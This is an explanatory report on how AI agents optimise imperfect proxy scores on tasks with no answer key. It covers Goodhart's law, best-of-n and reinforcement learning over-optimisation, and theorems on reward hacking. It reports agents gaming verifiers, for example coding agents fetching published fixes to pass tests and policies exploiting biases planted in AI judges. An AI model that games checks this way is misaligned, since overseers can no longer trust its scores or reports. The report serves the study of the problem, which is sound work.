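# Optimising imperfect proxy metrics when agents act on tasks with no clear correctness test

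## Agents, proxies and tasks without an answer key

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web search, a database connection or a code editor. Developers improve agents largely by scoring their work and favouring whatever scored well. When a task has an answer key, as school arithmetic does, the score is easy to produce and hard to dispute. Many of the jobs people give agents have no answer key, such as finding out why something went wrong, writing a report or designing a web page. For these, developers use proxies for quality, such as a checklist, another AI model's opinion or users' reactions. An agent's proxy score can keep rising while its work gets no better, and sometimes while its work gets worse.

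An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and writes an action, such as a database query. Ordinary software executes the query and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, and the loop continues until it submits a finished product. The *trajectory* is the full record of these steps, including every tool call and its result. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), says a coding agent's trajectory covers the commands, file inspections, test runs, network accesses and edits behind the final code change. The paper notes that tests usually run only on the finished code, so they can show that the code passes but not whether the agent fixed the bug itself or found the published fix online.

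### Targets, proxies and verifiers

The *target* is what the person who set the task wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable score that developers use instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives three familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) for working code.

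The *verifier* is whatever produces the proxy score, such as a test suite, a person, another agent or an AI judge. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work. It often uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met, usually written for one task. The Qwen Team holds that any verifier is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself". To check whether gains on the proxy are real, developers use a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent judge that they keep out of training. The reference judge is also a proxy, but the agent has had no chance to adapt to it.

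Verifiers can reject good work or credit work that does not deserve it. The second error is called a *false pass*. Both errors mislead training, because wrongful rejections penalise correct behaviour and false passes reinforce incorrect behaviour, but an agent can exploit only false passes.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score in a way that does not serve the target, or harms it. Sources differ on whether the agent has to cheat. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special kind of false pass, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for example by downloading the official solution, whereas an ordinary false pass comes from a gap in the tests. Rogero uses the term more broadly and includes a case from 2026 that involved no cheating. OpenAI had built a reward model (a model trained to give scores) to encourage a "Nerdy" persona in ChatGPT. Answers that mentioned goblins and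 similar creatures happened to score higher, so the trained models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train further models, which learned to do the same. The broader usage suits tasks without an answer key better, because on such tasks it is often unclear whether an agent has found a loophole or has just learned what the verifier scores highly, and neither helps the person who wanted good work.

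### What developers do with a score

A score has the least effect when a developer uses it only to measure an agent, by running the agent on a set of tasks and averaging the results. Measurement does not change the agent, so a flaw in the verifier only makes the average wrong.

Developers can also use a proxy score to choose which output reaches the user, without changing the model. In *best-of-n* selection, the agent makes n attempts at one task and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest proxy score.

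In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts at many tasks, the verifier scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The *policy* is the model under training or selection, seen as a rule for choosing actions.

The same flaw in a proxy metric does more harm when the metric is optimised harder. Suppose an AI judge wrongly passes one in twenty poor reports, and an agent writes only poor reports. When the judge is used only for measurement, the pass rate is 5% instead of zero, which is tolerable. But if the agent writes 16 reports on one question and keeps the one that scores best, the chance that at least one gets a false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, if the judge's errors are independent. The chance rises even though the judge is as accurate as before. Reports by one agent tend to share their faults,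 so the real figure would probably be lower. Reinforcement learning can push it higher, because once a policy finds something that triggers a false pass, training makes the policy produce it more often.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes a policy towards a high proxy score. It increases with larger n and longer training. A common measure of its effect is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimised policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. If π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy produces an output y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of the same output, the divergence is the sum, over all outputs, of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when nothing has changed. If optimisation eliminates outputs that made up half of the starting model's total probability and doubles the probability of each remaining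 output, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

### What leaves a task without a correctness test

One cause is an underspecified goal. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it, and that nobody can list such results in advance. Coding tasks can have this problem too. Some of the task descriptions the team examined were only a few words long, and others referred to private chats that the agent could not open. The real requirement lay in a project's conventions or in what its maintainers took for granted.

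Quality may also have several dimensions that trade off against one another. For web pages, the Qwen Team's judges assess function, appearance, layout and ease of use. Two people could agree on all four marks for two pages and still disagree about which page is better, because one of them cares more about appearance. A fuller task description would help only if it also specified how much appearance matters relative to function. Most people who commission a web page have no such weighting in mind, so whoever writes a weighted rubric has to invent one.

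The outcome may also arrive late or never. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test on a general population. Advice is also hard to test because the client either follows it or ignores it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

Distinguishing these causes helps because they call for different remedies. An agent can ask questions about an unclear goal, and someone with authority can settle a trade-off, but neither step makes results available sooner if they won't be known until next year.

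### From a sum to a research report

This problem is worse for some tasks than others. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are as well as passed or failed.

A competition mathematics problem with an answer key is near the easy end of the scale, largely because of the key. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers without a key takes about as long as doing the addition. So a task's place on the scale depends partly on how much work someone has done beforehand to make it easy to check.

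The next case is code with tests, where the preparation can be elaborate. The Qwen Team starts from a real repair to a public software project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and accepts the tests as a verifier only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The resulting check is quick, automatic and repeatable, but this process does not ensure that the tests match the request. The team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that a correct solution would fail because the expected output contained a typo.

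A web page is harder to check, for the reasons already given. Essays and research reports take a long time to check even for factual accuracy. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A report whose every statement is true can still leave out the point that matters or draw the wrong conclusion. Proposals, such as the diet or a choice of research direction, are the hardest to check.

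Wei then claims a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Some evidence fits this claim. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found the speed-up in AI progress mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included tasks requiring judgement in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

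Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. Todd puts AI only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks. Todd also regards verifiability as a matter of degree, and argues that the usual training techniques still work on these tasks but take longer. The objection seems right, and METR's results on judgement are compatible with it because they measure how well agents perform, not how fast they improve. But any claim of progress on such tasks needs some way of scoring them. Todd's examples include a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments, and a score on that benchmark is a proxy. Estimates of how fast agents are improving at this kind of work therefore depend partly on how good the proxies are.

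### Goodhart's law

The concern that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target long predates AI agents. It is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to a paper Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. Goodhart wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

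Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of Goodhart's own later encyclopedia entry, says that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The entry also describes the "law" as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

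The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, the sentence concerned examination performance. Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and McIntyre (2000) credits her with a more succinct and general statement of the law.

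Strathern's version is more general, but it omits parts of Goodhart's. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that tends to fail under pressure, whereas Strathern mentions only the measure, not the thing it was meant to track, and drops the word "tend". She also uses "target" for the number that people must hit, which this report calls the proxy. Goodhart's 1975 wording is more useful for agents, because pressure comes in degrees and a proxy can be worth optimising for a while. The Qwen Team describes training similarly, with a verifier that gives useful guidance at first and problems that begin when the policy outgrows it. Later writers have distinguished at least four mechanisms by which the relationship can fail.

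Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who are scored by a formula, such as a lender's, and who can inflate a characteristic it uses at a cost. If the formula gives the characteristic a weight β, and inflating it by an amount a has a cost of (c/2)a², a person gains βa in score. The best choice is then a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c without changing anything the lender cares about. Doubling the weight quadruples this unearned part of the score. In this model, inflation makes the reported characteristic differ from the real one, while the relationship between the real characteristic and the outcome stays the same.

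### An example: the shop with rising returns

A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 orders a quarter. Its returns rose from 800 one quarter to 1,200 the next. The owner gives an agent access to the shop's database and asks it why returns have risen. The agent must write a report with a recommendation.

Boots accounted for 240 of the 400 extra returns. The shop sold 2,000 pairs in each quarter, and returns of boots rose from 200 to 440. Returns on the other 8,000 orders rose from 600 to 760. Between the quarters, the shop moved all its boots to a new supplier and made returns free.

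One report might attribute the increase to the supplier, because boots produced 240 of the 400 extra returns. Another might add that the return rate on everything else also rose, from 7.5% to 9.5%, and attribute that rise to free returns. If free returns raised the rate for boots by the same two percentage points, they also explain 40 of the extra boot returns, so the policy accounts for 200 extra returns and the supplier for the other 200. But boot buyers may respond to free returns more strongly than other customers, and no query can measure the difference, because the shop never sold the old supplier's boots with free returns.

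The owner's question also leaves out things the owner cares about. Ending free returns might bring the number down but also drive away regular customers, and the owner may not realise how much losing them matters until reading a report that recommends the change.

| What the owner wants | What a verifier can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| The real causes of the rise, in roughly the right proportions | Whether the figures in the report match the database | Correct figures can support a wrong explanation |
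| A fair test of rival explanations | Whether the report mentions other explanations | Whether the agent tested them or only listed them |
| A recommendation that works | The return rate in the next quarter | The result comes months late, mixes in the season and other changes, and lacks a comparison |
| A report that the owner can understand and act on | The owner's rating after reading it | The owner gives the rating before knowing whether the report is right |
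| Honesty about what the data cannot settle | An AI judge's mark for stating uncertainty | Stock caveats can earn the same mark as the one that matters here |
| No harm to things the owner did not mention, such as the loyalty of regular customers | Very little, unless someone thinks to add a criterion | Most of it |

If someone checked every figure against the database, both the report that blames the supplier and the report that splits the blame would pass. A busy owner might well rate the first higher because it is shorter, gives a single cause and ends in a simple instruction.

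## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from what it measures

The checks on the shop's reports were fallible before anyone had optimised against them. Optimisation widens the gap between a score and the quality it is meant to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A designer should know which one applies before deciding how hard to optimise, because more optimisation still improves the work under the mildest mechanism but can make it worse under the others.

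### The four mechanisms in the shop

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the agent writes 100 reports on the returns and an AI judge scores them all. The top-scoring report is probably good, but the judge probably also overrated it by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four kinds and say it is unavoidable, because selecting on an inexact score always selects partly for the error.

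*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimisation reaches cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and what it measures no longer holds. In ordinary reports, more correct figures may go with more careful work, but a report with 400 correct figures is unreadable. The relationship can fail because the designer fitted too simple a rule to the cases seen so far, or because the rule was right for those cases but the world works differently beyond them, as when the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

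Unhappy customers send things back, so the return rate is a reasonable sign of dissatisfaction. If the agent recommends charging for returns and the company does so, the rate will fall, but customers won't be any happier with their boots. This is *causal* Goodhart, in which someone intervenes on the measure, or on a step between the goal and the measure, and breaks the connection that made the measure informative. Picking out past quarters with low return rates would not break this connection, because it doesn't change why customers return things.

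*Adversarial* Goodhart needs another party with its own aims. If the boot supplier learns that the shop ranks suppliers by recorded returns, it can refund customers directly, so those returns never reach the shop's database. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the conflicting aim. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An agent trained on a judge's score resembles the cobra breeders, because the training itself gives it a tendency to raise the score.

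The mechanisms often occur together. The regressional one is the easiest to calculate, and the calculation gives a baseline for the rest.

### What a noisy judge costs

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, and each receives a proxy score U = V + X, where V is the report's true quality and X is the judge's error. V and X are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

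If the judge could see quality directly, the best of the 100 reports would have an average quality of 2.51, the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws. But the judge sees only the score U, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of the 100 scores therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so on average each makes up half of the highest score. The winning report has an average true quality of about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

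*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when V and X are normally distributed with means of zero, a report that scores u has an expected quality of u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Someone who knows the two variances can use this rule to correct the score, here by halving it.

The winning score is therefore twice the chosen report's actual quality. Choosing by score still works well, since the chosen report has a quality of 1.77 and an average report has a quality of 0. Making ten times as many attempts with the same judge raises the winner's quality to about 2.29. Keeping 100 attempts and halving the standard deviation of the judge's error raises it to about 2.24, so halving the error helps almost as much as generating 900 extra reports.

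In this model, quality keeps rising with more selection, though more slowly than the score. This result depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare.

### When rare, large errors win

Suppose instead that the judge measures quality exactly, except that one report in 1,000 contains something that inflates its score by a huge and widely varying amount. These reports are no better or worse than the others. With 10 attempts, the winner's quality averages about 1.5. With 100 attempts it rises to about 2.3, because the batch usually contains no inflated report. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one inflated report is 63%, and average quality drops to about 1.2. With 10,000 attempts, an inflated report wins almost every time, so the winner has a very high score but is on average no better than a report picked at random.

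An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that quality and error are independent, that the error meets a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the threshold for accepting an output rises, the average quality of accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. If the error is still independent but has light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit instead.

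El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is decisive. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' result fits the weak law, because quality returns to its starting level. Quality ends lower only if high scores go with bad work, as they do when the agent takes effort away from something the judge doesn't mark.

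Reinforcement learning commonly subtracts a penalty from the score, so that training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is meant to limit how much the policy can exploit the judge by keeping it close to the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence.

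The proof works by making very rare outputs slightly less rare. Suppose the judge's error exceeds t in a fraction 1/t² of outputs. One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points on average, at a divergence of about 0.08. Rarer outputs can give the same gain with less divergence. One output in a trillion has an error above a million, so producing such outputs once in every 100,000 attempts also adds at least 10 points, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The rest of the work is unchanged, so average quality barely moves. This fails with normally distributed errors, because hugely overrated outputs are then so rare that producing them even occasionally requires a large divergence.

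The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case quality might still rise. They also note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophe. An AI judge that marks out of ten cannot make an error of a million. But it can still give ten to a poor report and nine to a good one, and best-of-n will then pick the poor one.

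The evidence on real judges is limited but mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 short texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have had a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for such a large divergence. But a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. The tests also covered texts of at most 133 tokens (word fragments), far shorter than the full report a judge would read from an agent. And the favourable theorems assume that the error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate.

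### What the score leaves out

A judge can also mark some aspects of the work with perfect accuracy and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a score that depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

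Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Utility is then 16 and the proxy score is 2. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20 and the proxy score is 10. The proxy can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, it stops when they reach zero and revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each. The proxy score and utility are then both 14.1, which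 leaves utility lower than at the start. This happens even though the judge measures revenue and engagement without noise or error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a decline is certain under two conditions. Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person worse off, whichever attributes it contains and whichever route the robot takes. The guarantee doesn't hold if the omitted attributes can't get much worse. For the shop, omitting a preference about fonts can do only limited damage, while omitting the loyalty of regular customers can do much more.

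Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the early gains in the example follow from a general condition. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. In the example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy contains the two most sensitive attributes. If a proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and values them correctly, and the robot does not waste resources, then any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1 and this guarantee no longer applies. They propose revising the proxy regularly as the most sensitive attributes change, and keeping the robot slow enough for people to do so.

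Economists had studied the same problem in employment. In their 1991 paper on multitask principal–agent problems, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot. In their starkest case, the worker will put in some effort for a flat wage and does not mind which task it goes to. Suppose the worker puts in eight hours, split evenly as asked, and the employer's benefit is the product of the hours on the two tasks, or 4 × 4 = 16. A bonus for each measured hour might raise the total to ten hours, but the worker would spend them all on the measured task, and the benefit would be 10 × 0 = 0. The employer does best to pay a flat wage, even though the measure is accurate.

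The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, or if the worker enjoys the unmeasured task, a bonus does less harm and may help. For the shop's agent, checking figures against the database and looking for rival explanations may support each other, since both involve running queries. Polishing the prose competes with both when the agent has a limited number of steps. Rewarding polish is therefore riskier than rewarding correct figures, however accurately the judge can mark polish. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people drafting contracts, since neither can translate everything they intend into enforceable terms.

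### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

A designer might look for a proxy that omits things but never rewards a change for the worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

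One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, this proxy becomes hackable too. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 on average. Language models choose their outputs at random from a probability distribution, so they resemble the robot that can act at random.

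Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general when there are finitely many states and actions. A policy's total reward adds up the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Total reward is therefore a linear function of these visit counts, and any linear function has a single direction of steepest increase. Unless the proxy and the true reward point in exactly the same direction, some change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The only pairs for which no such change exists, called unhackable, are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward gives every policy the same total, and neither kind helps someone who wants a simpler score.

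The argument requires only that the policy can change a little in every direction, so it also covers the policies close to a given base policy, as *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, points out. Staying near the starting model therefore does not make a proxy unhackable. Finite sets of policies are an exception, since useful unhackable proxies do exist for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this exception, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The exception is of little practical help because the proof obtains the proxy by altering the true reward very slightly, and a designer who knew the true reward that well would not need a proxy.

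This theorem is strong, but it uses a very strict standard. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. The standard is also symmetrical, so a score for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

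### Proxies that hold up for a while

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to how people choose proxies in practice. A traffic engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated among ordinary drivers. They call a score a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

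In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the optimised policy used the few automated cars it controlled to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Average speed rose because the motorway was clear, but drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In all five environments the team tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint left the true reward well below where it began. However, earlier researchers had already used several of these environments as examples of reward hacking.

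This definition leaves out some cases that a user would still object to. An agent that learns to flatter the judge, and whose reports are nevertheless slightly better than before, is not reward hacking in this sense. What the definition offers in return is a guarantee. Measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Then the true gain is at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

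Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For a task with a single output y, χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the optimised policy's outputs.

If r = 0.8, proxy scores are normally distributed, and the developer keeps only the best-scoring half of the outputs, each remaining output becomes twice as likely, so χ² = 1. The average proxy score rises by 0.80 standard deviations, and the guaranteed true gain is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25. If the developer keeps only the best tenth, χ² = 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75. The subtracted term is now 1.80, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the bound no longer guarantees a true gain.

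Keeping the tenth of outputs with the highest proxy scores may still be a good idea. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, those outputs would average 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 standard deviations above the mean true reward. But they could also be bad despite that correlation, because it mostly reflects how ordinary outputs behave. The smaller the fraction a developer keeps, the more the result depends on outputs that contributed little to the measured correlation.

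### The over-optimisation curves

The theorems do not establish where the turning point lies in practice. Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised GPT-3 series language models against these smaller reward models and tracked the score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

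That score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and true reward starts at zero, their results fit two curves:

- for best-of-n, true reward = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, true reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, then found that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

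For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of attempts. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks where α − 2βd = 0, which gives d = 2.5. The KL divergence is then 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 attempts.

| Attempts (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
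| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. A developer who stops at 100 attempts gets 94% of the best possible result with a fourteenth of the attempts, and one who goes on to 60,000 still gets 93%. With these values, true reward would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion attempts.

With natural logarithms, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in either coefficient can move the peak a long way. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a safe divergence limit for one method from the limit for the other.

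Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's flaws sooner.

Independent, normally distributed errors slow improvement but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude from the downturn that the errors must have had some other distribution, or that mechanisms besides the regressional one contributed.

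These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, each task was a single response to a prompt, and the "true" reward was itself a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the true reward, and found that a policy could hack it when optimised strongly enough. A developer of a present-day agent would have to measure α and β for that agent.

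*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that, as optimisation strengthens, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. The stated conditions are broad. True reward must be bounded, and stronger optimisation must steadily shift probability towards outputs with higher proxy scores.

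Even when those conditions hold, a developer who sees quality start to fall can't be sure that the best point has passed. Suppose the reports between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the judge's scores are good (worth 1), those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles are flashy but useless (worth 0), the top 0.1% are good again, and everything below the median is useless. One attempt has an average value of 0.40. Best-of-3 raises it to 0.61, best-of-50 lowers it to 0.05 and best-of-5,000 raises it to 0.99. Both conditions hold here, yet average quality rises, falls and rises again. Average quality would have a single peak if the quality of reports rose and then fell as their proxy score increased. This is plausible for many judges, but a developer has to check it.

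### Is reward hacking inevitable?

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective" and cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues in support. The theorem shows that, for almost any imperfect proxy, some change to the policy raises the score and lowers the true reward. It does not show that training will make that change, which depends on where the policy starts, what it tries and how long training lasts.

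Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem comes much closer to explaining the divergence, because it concerns what happens as optimisation continues. It requires real trade-offs between attributes, an omitted attribute that can get very bad, and an optimiser that pushes the proxy as far as it will go. Many open-ended tasks plausibly meet the first two conditions, but actual training runs stop well short of the third. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on selection requires heavy-tailed errors, and even then it predicts wasted effort rather than harm.

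Experimental results are mixed too. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in AI judges, and the policies exploited them in six of eight settings. They suspect that in the other two, the policy rarely produced the favoured behaviour by chance and would have needed more training to discover it.

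That explanation may well be right, but it makes the inevitability claim hard to refute, since any run without hacking might just have been too short. A narrower claim is defensible, namely that quality will always fall somewhat short of the score when people select on an imperfect score. Actual harm is likely if optimisation against a fixed proxy continues long enough and the proxy omits something important that competes with what it includes. Neither claim implies that a developer should expect harm from the first round of selection.

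Mild optimisation has good theoretical support when the proxy correlates with the target on the agent's current work, covers whatever most needs improving, and has no rare but enormous errors. The benefit lasts as long as the policy's outputs stay similar to those that showed the correlation. Developers can keep them similar by stopping optimisation early, penalising divergence, or choosing at random among the better outputs, as a *quantiliser* does.

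For the shop, asking for 16 reports and keeping the one the judge scores highest is probably worthwhile. Training the agent for weeks against the same judge is much riskier. In best-of-n, each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence from the starting model, so a developer runs out of money long before going far past the peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run about quadrupled it.

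## Choosing who or what judges the work

The first design decision is who or what judges the work, because how hard a developer can safely optimise depends on this verifier. *The Verification Horizon* sets out three requirements for a verifier. *Scalability* means that it can score as much work as training needs, using few enough resources to be practical. *Faithfulness* is how fully the score reflects what the user wants. *Robustness* means that the score stays faithful on unusual or adversarial work, and as the policy gets better at raising the score.

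The paper claims that most existing verifiers meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a model can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but cannot keep up with training.

In the paper's own results, a coding model trained without any check on its methods passed the tests in 69% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. In 29% of attempts, or about two in five passes, it passed after a suspicious shortcut, such as fetching the published fix, according to a behaviour monitor the team had built. The model might have solved some of those problems without the shortcut, but passing the tests was not very robust evidence that it had solved a problem itself.

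The faithfulness of AI judges is also uneven. The Qwen Team collected web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks and had AI judges mark them against checklists averaging 25.9 items. About 38% of the items concerned function, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. All six combinations of judge model, prompt and reasoning effort that the team tried ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, which was also close to the human ranking. The reported rank correlations imply that the AI judges and humans disagreed on the order of only three or four of the 28 pairs of models.

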